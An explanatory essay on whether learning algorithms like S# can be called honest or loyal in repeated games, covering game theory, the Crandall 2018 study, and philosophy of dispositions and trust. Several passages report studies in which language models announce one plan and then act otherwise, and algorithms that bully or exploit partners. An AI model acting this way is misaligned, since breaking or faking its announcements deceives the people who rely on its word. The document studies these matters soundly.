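# Whether learning algorithms can be called honest or loyal in repeated games

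## Repeated games, learning algorithms and the words honesty and loyalty

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over many rounds. Each player's result depends on what the others choose, and players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Researchers use these games to study cooperation between people and between computer programs. Some programs do what they announce and keep cooperating with a partner who cooperates. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built a learning algorithm of this kind, S#, and described its conduct as honest and loyal, more so than that of the people in their experiment.

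People disagree about whether learning algorithms can be called honest or loyal. Some think honest behaviour is all it takes for an algorithm to be honest. Others think only a being that can mean what it says, or owe something to someone, can be honest or loyal, so the words apply to software at most figuratively. A third group thinks the game's payoffs explain the behaviour completely and the words add nothing to the explanation.

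### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from one game and its relatives. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. They then receive points, with the first player's points given first:

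| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection therefore earns more whatever the other player does, and two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing only their own move.

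The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, not their exact values. Exploiting a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then being exploited. Researchers often add that two rounds of mutual cooperation must give a player more than one round of exploiting and one of being exploited. Here, mutual cooperation gives each player 6 points over two rounds and alternating gives 5, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

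### Repetition

A player who meets the same partner again can answer a defection with a defection. This gives players a reason to cooperate, but only if they don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game ends at round 100, both should defect in that round because nothing follows it. Round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely behave like this outside the last few rounds, but the argument is valid on its assumptions, and experimenters usually avoid it by leaving the length of the game to chance. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. If δ is 0.75, players can expect an average of three more rounds.

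How large δ has to be follows from the payoffs. Take a partner who plays a strategy called grim, which cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 3 points in every round, an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5 points now and 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

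3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.75 the totals are 12 and 8. Both players always defecting is still an equilibrium, however large δ is, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers and found that cooperation rises with δ, and much more steeply once people have some experience. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that 49% of subjects cooperate in the first round of their first game when δ is about 0.1, and 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth game, the estimates are 20% and 81%. Yet across all the games in which cooperation could be an equilibrium, only about half of these experienced players cooperated in the first round.

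### Cheap talk

Many experiments also let players send messages before they move. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when they don't change the payoffs or bind anyone. If a player announces "I will cooperate" and this persuades the partner to cooperate, the player can still defect and collect 5. A deposit that the player forfeits by defecting would not be cheap talk, because it changes the payoffs.

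Such messages often change how players behave, although in theory players may reasonably ignore them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small language models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. The models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

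### What a learning algorithm does in the game

A learning algorithm has two parts that are easy to confuse. Its policy is what it would do in each situation at a given moment. Its learning rule is the fixed procedure for changing that policy in response to results.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses five numbers to describe the policy of a player whose choices depend only on the previous round. They are the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

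Q-learning, a common learning rule, shows how such a policy changes. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates, one for each move in each situation, of how well that move pays in the long run. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies the prisoner's dilemma version, in which the situation is again the outcome of the previous round. The algorithm usually makes the move with the higher estimate and now and then makes a random one. After each round it revises the estimate for the move it has just made:

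new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [(1 − δ) × payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result can shift an estimate.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and δ is 0.75, and that after a round of mutual cooperation the estimates are 2.90 for cooperating and 2.80 for defecting, so the policy in that situation is to cooperate. The algorithm then defects in a random move, the partner cooperates, and the algorithm receives 5 points. If the best estimate in the situation that follows is also 2.80, the bracket comes to 3.35 and the estimate for defecting rises to 2.91. The policy after mutual cooperation is now to defect, although the learning rule has not changed. If the partner retaliates, low payoffs in the following rounds will pull the estimates down again, and the policy may change back.

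The learning rule alone does not determine where this process ends. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports that the starting estimates also affect the outcome, and that two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma may never settle on a policy, with oscillations that appear only after millions of steps. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of learners that adjust their policies by small steps towards higher payoffs. Differences in learning rate between individuals could decide whether that population ended in unconditional defection or stable cooperation. So a description of an algorithm's policy, such as "it sticks with a cooperative partner", may be true one day but false of the policy that the same rule has produced a week later, or with a different partner.

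Language models, by contrast, usually play with fixed weights, the numbers set in training that determine how they respond to text. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt and adds the result of each round, and the model produces its next move from all of that text. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) defines as adapting to new tasks from information in the prompt without any update to the model's parameters. One could equally say that the model has a single policy covering every possible history, and that only the history changes. In the experiments of *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. The researchers reset the models between games, so nothing a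 model had picked up about its partner carried over to the next game.

### Dispositions

Calling a person honest says something about what they would do, including in circumstances that have not come up, as well as what they have done so far. Philosophers call a lasting tendency of this sort a disposition. Their usual example is a fragile glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if it sits in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object actually does is ever necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

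The same gap between record and disposition opens up in the prisoner's dilemma. Here are four well-known policies in the five-number form, where 1 means "always cooperates" and 0 means "always defects":

| Policy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
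| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When any two of these policies play each other, or one plays a copy of itself, both players cooperate in every round. They use only the first two columns, which are identical for all four policies, so a record of a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation fits all four equally well. It also fits a program that counts rounds and defects after the thousandth. To tell the policies apart, someone has to make the partner defect and watch the reply, or read the five numbers directly. A language model's policy can't be read so simply, which is why researchers rely heavily on putting models into situations they have not yet met.

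Even a direct test can mislead, because something outside the object may produce the result. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck. A sturdy styrofoam dish does break if someone who hates the sound tears it apart. Tests of algorithms can mislead in both ways. If an operator replaces a program's every defection with cooperation, its moves look cooperative even though its own policy is to defect.

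Philosophers disagree about how to describe these cases. Many say that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing only blocks the effect. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that, while wrapped, the glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Their reply lets a thing's surroundings help determine its dispositions, whereas David Lewis held that dispositions depend on the thing alone. If an algorithm cooperates because its partner would otherwise punish it, the choice between these accounts affects whether its steady cooperation is a trait of the algorithm or of its situation.

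### Sincerity and follow-through

In a game with messages, a player can be "honest" in at least two senses. Sincerity means announcing what one plans or believes at the time, and follow-through means doing what one announced, whether or not one meant it. A friend who promises to help with a move and intends to, but then stays in bed, was sincere but did not follow through. If the friend never intended to help but turned up anyway, they followed through without having been sincere.

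Experiments do not always measure both sincerity and follow-through. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a game and a set of public announcements, including one in the model's own name, and had each model choose its move privately. The models departed from the announcement made in their name in 56.6% of the scenarios, and the paper classes every such departure as a lie. But the experimenters wrote the announcements, which therefore did not express any plan of the model's, so the figure measures follow-through and not sincerity.

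In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each model to write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. An announcement was insincere if it differed from the plan, and broken if the model then acted differently. Insincere and broken announcements differed most clearly when five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which someone must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In 27.9% of cases, the model announced what it had planned and then did something else. Only 4.5% of the announcements it broke in this game were ones it had already planned to break. The researchers point out that this measure is limited because the private plan is also text the model generates, and may not reflect the computation that led to the move.

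What Crandall and colleagues counted as honesty in people was whether they kept their verbal commitments, which is follow-through.

### Loyalty and repetition

Their measure of loyalty was also just a count of behaviour. A player is loyal if it does not depart from mutual cooperation once the two players have established it. This is narrower than repeating any move. Lorè and colleagues measured how often a model changed its move between rounds, and they designed the measure to disregard which move persists, so ten rounds of mutual defection score the same as ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The messages also made cooperation more common in their data, but they had to check that separately.

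Steady cooperation is not enough for loyalty in the everyday sense either, because people who call a friend loyal usually mean that the friend sticks by someone in particular. All four policies in the table above would get a perfect score on the measure of loyalty when paired with one another. Yet one of them, unconditional cooperation, is a single instruction that ignores who the partner is and what the two have done together. It would cooperate just as steadily with a partner who exploited it in every round.

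People who call a friend loyal usually also mean that the friend had some reason to leave. In Harmony, one of the games Lorè and colleagues used, each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, so a player who cooperates for ten rounds has resisted no temptation. The prisoner's dilemma offers a small temptation. Defecting on a cooperative partner earns 2 extra points in that round, but if the partner plays grim and δ is 0.75, it leaves the player 4 points worse off overall. A player that keeps cooperating under those conditions may be loyal, or may be doing so only because it earns more.

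## The study that called an algorithm honest and loyal

S# keeps cooperating with cooperative partners, and anyone can trace why because its designers published its rules. An international team led by Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, designed it to cooperate with people and programs whose interests only partly matched its own. It had to do this in many different games and within a few rounds. The study appeared in 2018, and language models have since become the usual subjects of such experiments. Unlike S#, which picks from ready-made strategies and sentences, a language model writes its own messages.

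### A tournament of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 existing algorithms in games with two players and two moves each. If each player ranks the four possible outcomes without ties, there are 144 such games, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms played one another for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The researchers then ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, worst relative score, and success in a simulated population where high-scoring algorithms multiply. Some of the rankings were as follows, with 1 the best and 25 the worst:

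| Algorithm | Best rank | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Bully (insists on the deal that suits it best) | 1 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Generous tit for tat | 8 | 15.3 | 23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Random moves | 23 | 24.4 | 25 |

S++, which Crandall had published four years earlier, finished first or second on every measure at every game length. Simple policies such as win-stay, lose-shift do well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across all 144 games. They did especially badly in long games because they don't adapt to their partner.

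S++ was less successful with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, it cooperated with copies of itself, but S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People playing each other also failed to cooperate consistently. In a preprint of the paper, Crandall and colleagues suggested that S++ failed with people because it could neither send messages nor respond to them. They added both abilities and called the result S#. In a game without messages, S# and S++ are the same algorithm.

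### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ is an expert algorithm, which means it chooses from a set of "experts", each a complete strategy for the game. It follows one expert for a while, then decides whether to keep it or switch. The experts are mostly simple, and during a game S++ mainly learns which one to follow with its current partner.

Before the first round, S++ uses the payoffs to work out what deals the two players could make. To keep deals simple enough for a partner to recognise, it considers only those that repeat one outcome or alternate between two. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, this gives six deals:

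| Deal | Average payoff to S++ | Average payoff to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| The players take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partner always cooperates, S++ cooperates every other round | 4 | 1.5 |
| S++ always cooperates, partner cooperates every other round | 1.5 | 4 |
| Partner always cooperates, S++ always defects | 5 | 0 |
| S++ always cooperates, partner always defects | 0 | 5 |

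S++ selects five deals that range from fair to very unequal, and makes two experts from each. One plays its own side of the deal. The other, called a trigger strategy, also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, until the partner is worse off than if it had kept the deal.

In one example, an expert uses a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, which pays the partner 3 points a round. A partner who defects gets 5 points in that round. The expert then defects too, so the partner gets at most 1 point in the next round and at most 6 in total, the same as two rounds of cooperation would have paid. After a second round of punishment, the partner has at most 7 points, compared with 9 for three rounds of cooperation, and the expert goes back to cooperating. A partner who understands this does best by continuing to cooperate.

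Three more experts complete the set of 13. One makes the move with the best guaranteed payoff, and one is a defensive strategy that the researchers call preventative. The last is a small learning algorithm that estimates how the partner responds to each outcome and plays whatever earns the highest payoff against those responses.

S++ doesn't consider all 13 experts all the time. It gives each expert e_j a potential, ρ_j(t), which is the highest average payoff that S++ could expect from following it. It also keeps a single number called the aspiration level, α(t), for the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate in Q-learning.) At time t, S++ chooses only from the experts whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration:

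E(t) = {e_j : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}

It follows the chosen expert for m rounds, takes the average payoff R from those rounds, and updates the aspiration:

new α = λ^m × old α + (1 − λ^m) × R

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration moves towards what S++ has been earning.

S++ then has to decide whether to keep the expert. Crandall and colleagues describe the rule for this as satisficing, which means settling for a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, gives the formula. The algorithm keeps its current expert with probability

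min(1, (R/α)^n)

and otherwise draws an expert at random from those available. The exponent n is the number of different outcomes that came up while S++ was judging the expert, and in a steady run of mutual cooperation it is 1. If the aspiration is 3 and the expert has been earning 1.5, with n equal to 1, the chance of keeping it is one half. If the expert has been earning 3 or more, S++ keeps it for certain.

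### Why S++ stays with cooperation

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the aspiration starts at 4, the potential of the deal in which S++ cooperates only every other round. Mutual cooperation has a potential of 3, so the pruning rule excludes it. S++ tries for the unequal deal, the partner refuses, and both players end up defecting and earn 1 point a round. The aspiration falls to 3.70, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97.

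The aspiration of S++ is now below 3, and experts that offer mutual cooperation become available. If S++ draws one of them and the partner cooperates, S++ earns 3 points a round, and its aspiration climbs back towards 3, through 2.971 and 2.974, without ever passing it. The payoff is never lower than the aspiration, so the chance of keeping the expert is 1 after every round. S++ therefore keeps cooperating as long as the partner does.

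Crandall's 2014 experiments used a λ of 0.99. At that setting, the aspiration would take 41 rounds of mutual defection to fall below 3, but the result would be the same.

By this point S++ also has more profitable experts available, including the one with a potential of 4. It doesn't try them because it looks for an alternative only when its current payoff falls short. Many other algorithms keep experimenting even when they are doing well. EEE, for example, picks an expert at random with a small probability, which starts at 10% in Crandall's version. Given the same experts as S#, more conventional selection rules such as EEE established profitable relationships in far fewer games and with far fewer partners.

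The link between satisficing and cooperation was known long before S#. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players who each switch moves only when their payoff falls below their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. The researchers proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and random disturbances to them are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time in games that include the prisoner's dilemma.

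### How S# turns its plan into messages

S# can send messages before either player moves in each round. The players send their messages at the same time, so neither sees the other's before sending its own. The messages come from a list of 19 preset sentences, grouped into types such as praise, threats and hate.

Each expert has its own state machine, a diagram of possible situations with a rule for moving from one to the next and a message attached to each step. For a trigger strategy, it works roughly like this:

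1. At the start, S# announces the moves it expects from both players and threatens to punish a partner who departs from them.
2. If the partner keeps to the deal, S# sends praise.
3. If the partner departs from the deal, S# complains. If the partner also gained by it, S# announces a punishment.
4. While the punishment lasts, S# sends messages that express pleasure at the partner's losses.
5. Once the partner has lost more than it gained, S# announces forgiveness and proposes the deal again.

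These steps refer to fairness, punishment and forgiveness rather than the details of a particular game, so the same state machines work in almost any game. In more complicated games, S# proposes a "fair" or "cooperative" solution and leaves the partner to work out the moves.

When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only experts that would carry out that plan and meet its aspiration. If there are none, it ignores the proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, it accepts an offer of mutual cooperation once its aspiration is 3 or lower. A partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# takes less notice of a partner's proposals the more often the partner has broken them.

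S# also stops talking if its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, partly because a player who reveals its plans is easier to exploit and partly because people use silence as a punishment. So S# does not always disclose its plan, but what it does announce comes from the plan it is following.

### The experiments with people

Across three studies of S#, 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game with each other and with S#. In Chicken, the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way. In the Alternator Game, the players do best by taking turns getting the larger payoff. Participants played through a computer that hid who or what their partner was. In some conditions they could send messages, but only from the same list that S# used.

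Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as pairs involving people did with messages. When the copies could send messages, they cooperated far more consistently than those pairs. *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans* (Snow, 2017), a news story for *Science* magazine, reported that by the end of a game pairs of machines were cooperating almost 100% of the time, while people averaged about 60%.

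Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. Many could not tell whether they were playing a person or a machine.

The team also tested an early version of S#, which sent messages but ignored the replies, in a game where two players divide a set of nine blocks. Messages substantially raised its payoffs with people here too. But the experiments with people covered only five games in total, all with two players who knew each other's payoffs and could see each other's moves.

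### How the researchers measured loyalty and honesty

Crandall and colleagues measured loyalty as the percentage of pairs that never departed from mutual cooperation once they had kept it up for two consecutive rounds. The figures for pairs with at least one person come from 36 pairs of each kind, and the figures for pairs of machines come from 50 simulated runs of each game.

This percentage describes pairs, so a pair fails the test if the person defects, even if S# kept cooperating. The researchers add that S# seldom stopped cooperating once cooperation was established, whereas many people did. Those people almost always earned less as a result.

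"Mutual cooperation" also has a technical meaning here. It is each game's Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 point by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points more, for a product of 4. Taking turns at exploiting each other gives each an average of 1.5 points more, for a product of 2.25.

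Under the same definition, loyalty in the Alternator Game means alternating moves. With the payoffs that Crandall and others used in a related study, one player gets 100 and the other 40, and they swap in the next round, so each averages 70. A loyal player keeps letting the other have the 100 when it is the other's turn.

The study measured honesty by whether players carried out their own proposals. Crandall told the news site Inverse that about half of the participants broke at least one of their own proposals. That figure is a share of participants, not of proposals, so someone who broke one proposal in a long game is counted the same as someone who broke many.

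The team then estimated what would have happened if every participant had matched S# in these two respects, staying with mutual cooperation once it was established and keeping every verbal commitment, while the rest of their behaviour stayed the same. In that case, human pairs could have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S#. The assumption that nothing else would change is strong, since people whose partner always keeps their word may well start to behave differently themselves. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the gap between people and S# came from broken proposals and abandoned cooperation rather than slowness in finding a good deal.

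### Where the two traits came from

In *Let's make a deal*, an article from Brigham Young University's news service, Crandall attributed S#'s honesty to its programming and its loyalty to learning. He said, "It's programmed to not lie", and that it "also learns to maintain cooperation once it emerges". He had similarly told Snow, "The machine-learning algorithm learned to be loyal."

The description of S# as honest closely fits its design. The researchers wanted messages to match actions, so they had each expert generate messages from its own plan. S# has no procedure for planning one thing and announcing another. It can still fail to do what it announced, because it may switch to a different expert after announcing one expert's plan, and the paper says only that S# "typically" carries out the plans it proposes. But S# could not learn to deceive by playing, since learning affects which expert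 it follows and not how that expert's plan becomes a message.

S#'s loyalty has a less direct origin. S# keeps using any expert that earns enough, and in the prisoner's dilemma this leads to lasting cooperation with a partner who won't accept less than a fair deal, even though nobody wrote a rule for staying with a cooperative partner.

Whether S# "learned" to be loyal depends on which part of the algorithm we mean. During a game, its policy changes. It learns to cooperate with a particular partner as its aspiration falls and it settles on an expert. Its tendency to stop searching once the payoff is good enough is part of its learning rule, which stays the same throughout the game.

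In the university's article, Crandall also said that the algorithm "is learning that moral characteristics are good". This goes further than the design supports. S# tracks payoffs, potentials and an aspiration, and people dispute whether the resulting record of conduct justifies words like "honest" and "loyal".

### Bullying and threats

The same rules also produce behaviour that few people would praise. In a game of Chicken between two copies of S++, each first tried to bully the other and switched to fair experts only when that failed. Against the program Bully, which doesn't back down, S++ learned to give in. Against a simpler learning algorithm, it quickly settled on experts that took more than their share, and its partner learned to accept less.

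In the worked example, suppose the aspiration is again 4, but the partner now always cooperates. The expert that cooperates only every other round earns 3 and 5 points in turn, an average of 4. Because this matches the aspiration, S++ is certain to keep that expert. The rule that makes S++ continue cooperating can therefore also make it continue exploiting a partner who allows it. The loyalty measure misses this because it begins only after two rounds of mutual cooperation.

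*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in another block-sharing game. Players could settle for a safer division of the blocks or take turns getting the best ones, which paid more on average but required each to trust the other to give them up next time. The researchers compared 20 pairs of people, each playing 15 rounds, with pairs of programs running S#. People rarely bullied each other, but the programs did so more often, particularly when they could not send messages.

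Whiting and colleagues trace this to the pruning rule. A high initial aspiration excludes the safer division, so in the early rounds S# mostly tries either to get the best blocks every time or to take turns. When people could not talk, none of the ten pairs of people found the turn-taking solution, and most of their rounds ended in the safer division. The researchers think this difference in how people and S# treat risk helps explain why the two often failed to cooperate without messages.

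In the 2018 study, S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than the human participants did, and it sent less praise. Many of its threats were honest in the study's sense, because the experts that sent them did punish. A partner who betrayed S# might get the message "You will pay for that!" and then lose points over the next few rounds.

### Which ways of talking won people over

In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) tested whether the hostile tone was necessary. They gave S# four ways of communicating. One was courteous and followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Another stated facts without emotion, a third insulted the partner and boasted, and the last considered the partner's messages but sent none. They did the same with a version of EEE, the algorithm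 that occasionally picks experts at random.

Ninety-six people played four games of 50 rounds, each with a different way of talking. Half were paired with S# in all four games, and half with the version of EEE. The researchers measured influence by how often people cooperated with the algorithm and how much it earned. They measured popularity by how people rated its character and whether they wanted to play with it again.

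The courteous and factual versions did well on every measure, with almost no difference between them. The algorithms had the least influence when they were silent, even less than when they used insults. S# was unpopular in both cases.

The algorithms' moves also mattered. After a partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time, while the version of EEE did so only 27% of the time. People could therefore usually exploit EEE without retaliation, and they earned more with it than with S#. Yet they liked S# just as much as EEE when S# was courteous or factual.

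The measure of honesty covers little of what S# said, as the four ways of talking also show. After punishing a partner, the courteous version apologised, the factual one said it had punished them, and the rude one told them they deserved it. The same event in the algorithm prompted all three messages. A player can check a proposal or a threat against later moves, but no later move could show whether the apology was honest.

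In a second study, with 48 people, Oudah and colleagues tested a courteous version of S# that could not propose plans or understand its partner's proposals. It did no better than a silent version on any of the measures, while the full courteous version did better than both. Good manners alone were not enough to win people over; S# also had to tell them what it planned to do and let them answer with plans of their own.

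## The view that behaviour is enough

Someone playing a repeated game with S# needs to know whether it will do what it announces and whether it will keep cooperating. Some people think an algorithm that reliably does both is honest and loyal, at least in the sense that matters to its partners, whatever goes on inside it.

The scoring of repeated games provides a strong argument for this view, because players' points depend only on their moves. If two algorithms would respond identically to every possible course of a game, including every message, any strategy would earn the same expected total against both. Even if one algorithm meant what it said and the other meant nothing, no partner could find this out by playing, and the difference would not change what any partner earned.

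"Behaviour" here means what an algorithm is disposed to do as well as what it has done, so a program that cooperates for a thousand rounds and then defects does not count as a steady cooperator.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general reason for describing machines in terms of beliefs and goals. People can sometimes predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design. They can also assume that it has certain beliefs and goals and work out what a rational agent with them would do, which Dennett called the intentional stance in 1971. Someone playing a chess computer can't calculate its next move from its circuits, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, all it takes for a system to really have beliefs and goals is that people can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail this way.

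The intentional stance works fairly well for S#. A partner who assumes that S# wants a good deal and intends to carry out its threats will predict many of its moves. Anyone with the code can predict more, because they can also see when S# may switch experts and so break an announcement. Nobody can read a language model's policy from its weights in this way, so the intentional stance may be the best method available for language models.

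Dennett did not think every object qualifies. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that it won't move.

### Honest signals in animals

Biologists call an animal's signal honest if it reliably indicates the quality it advertises, whether or not the animal means to tell the truth. Larger red deer stags, for example, have longer vocal tracts, which give their roars a deeper resonance that small stags can't fully imitate. Rivals can therefore judge a stag's size from his roar.

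Biologists use "deceptive" in the same way. Females of some firefly species copy the flashes of other species' females, then eat the males that respond. By contrast, one philosophical definition requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. Thormann (2026) discusses this definition in connection with language models in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject the requirement of intent for robots. They focus on the one who is deceived, and cite human and animal cases in which no one intended to cause the false belief.

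S#'s announcements come from the plan it is following, which makes them honest in much the same way as the stag's roar. In the biological sense, an honest signal must also carry information, which a simple count of kept announcements doesn't measure. A program that announces cooperation before every round and cooperates in nine rounds out of ten keeps most of its announcements, but they never help a partner predict when it will defect.

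### Ethical behaviourism and betrayal

Calling an animal honest in the biological sense implies nothing about how people should treat it. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that a robot's behaviour can also settle how people should treat the robot, a position called ethical behaviourism. On this view, if a robot behaves as though it has a certain feeling, intention or ability, people have good reason to believe that it does and should normally treat it accordingly. Danaher claims that behaviour is the best available evidence of a feeling, but not that a feeling is nothing more than behaviour.

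Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains should not outweigh behaviour that is complete and consistent. Nobody can observe a partner's love directly, so everyone judges it by what the partner does. Some would add that the partner is a living thing with a brain, but some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and behave much like anyone else, and a brain scan showing this would not lead us to doubt their feelings.

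Under those two conditions, a pair of painted eyes does not show that a robot can see. An observer would have to check, for example, whether its gaze follows people around the room or whether it can describe their clothes. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against its owner's interests on others may be a false friend. In Danaher's view, this is because its behaviour is inconsistent, not because it lacks an inner feeling.

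Danaher is more worried about robots that hide something they can do, such as a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher calls this betrayal if the person and the robot have a close relationship. This follows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as a purchase, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks people can have thick relations with companion robots, partly because companies sell the robots for that role and partly because a shared history can create the bond.

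By that standard, fifty rounds against an anonymous partner would probably count as a thin relation, in which S# has few duties of loyalty to keep or break. Algorithms also raise a problem for the claim about evidence. The program that defects after the thousandth round cooperates completely and consistently until then, but anyone who reads its code will find the counter that triggers the defection. Danaher allows for evidence of hidden capacities, and code can provide a kind of evidence that people can't get about one another.

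### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer an account of trustworthiness that does not depend on a close relationship. Trustworthiness is broader than honesty or loyalty, but people usually expect a trustworthy partner to keep their word and not desert them.

Many philosophers think trustworthiness requires a certain psychology. Annette Baier holds that trustworthy people meet their commitments out of goodwill, and Nancy Potter holds that trustworthiness is a virtue of character. Simion and Kelp reply that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that finding out the car has no goodwill would not answer the question.

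On Katherine Hawley's less demanding account, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments, whatever their motives. One could apply this to AI by treating what a system is designed to do as its commitments. But then a cancer detector whose designers left out the simplest tumours would be as trustworthy as one that finds them, because both work as designed. A self-driving car that rejected every destination would also be trustworthy, since it would never break a commitment.

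Simion and Kelp instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Something is maximally trustworthy to do a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to do that task, and the closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is. When people simply call someone "trustworthy", they mean that the person comes close enough for the purpose at hand. Whether someone does depends on how strong the disposition is and how many obligations it covers. A trustworthy babysitter has to watch the children and feed them, but need not be good at diagnosing illnesses.

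An artefact's obligations come from its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a fact about how it should beat, although it has no idea of this. Artefacts can get functions from two sources:

- **Design:** a knife is for cutting because its maker intended it to cut.
- **History:** a knife is also for cutting because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to people and helps explain why knives still exist.

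If a system's history conflicts with its designers' plans, the history takes priority. Cancer detectors exist because they find tumours, so one that misses the simplest tumours fails to do what it is supposed to do, even if it works exactly as its designers planned.

On this account, S# can be trustworthy about its actions without understanding the messages it sends. Its designers wanted its messages to match its actions, and it has a strong disposition to do what it announces.

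### Replies to critics

In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion answer four critics. One of them, Fei Song, objects that only something we can trust can betray us, so their account wrongly implies that AI can betray people. They reply that this implication may be correct, and borrow an example from Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them any, so if he forgets they can be disappointed but not betrayed. Betrayal requires an expectation that someone *should* do something, and an AI's function gives people expectations of this kind.

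Dong-yong Choi doubts that having a function creates any obligation. Kelp and Simion answer that a function only determines how a thing should work when operating normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has not failed at anything.

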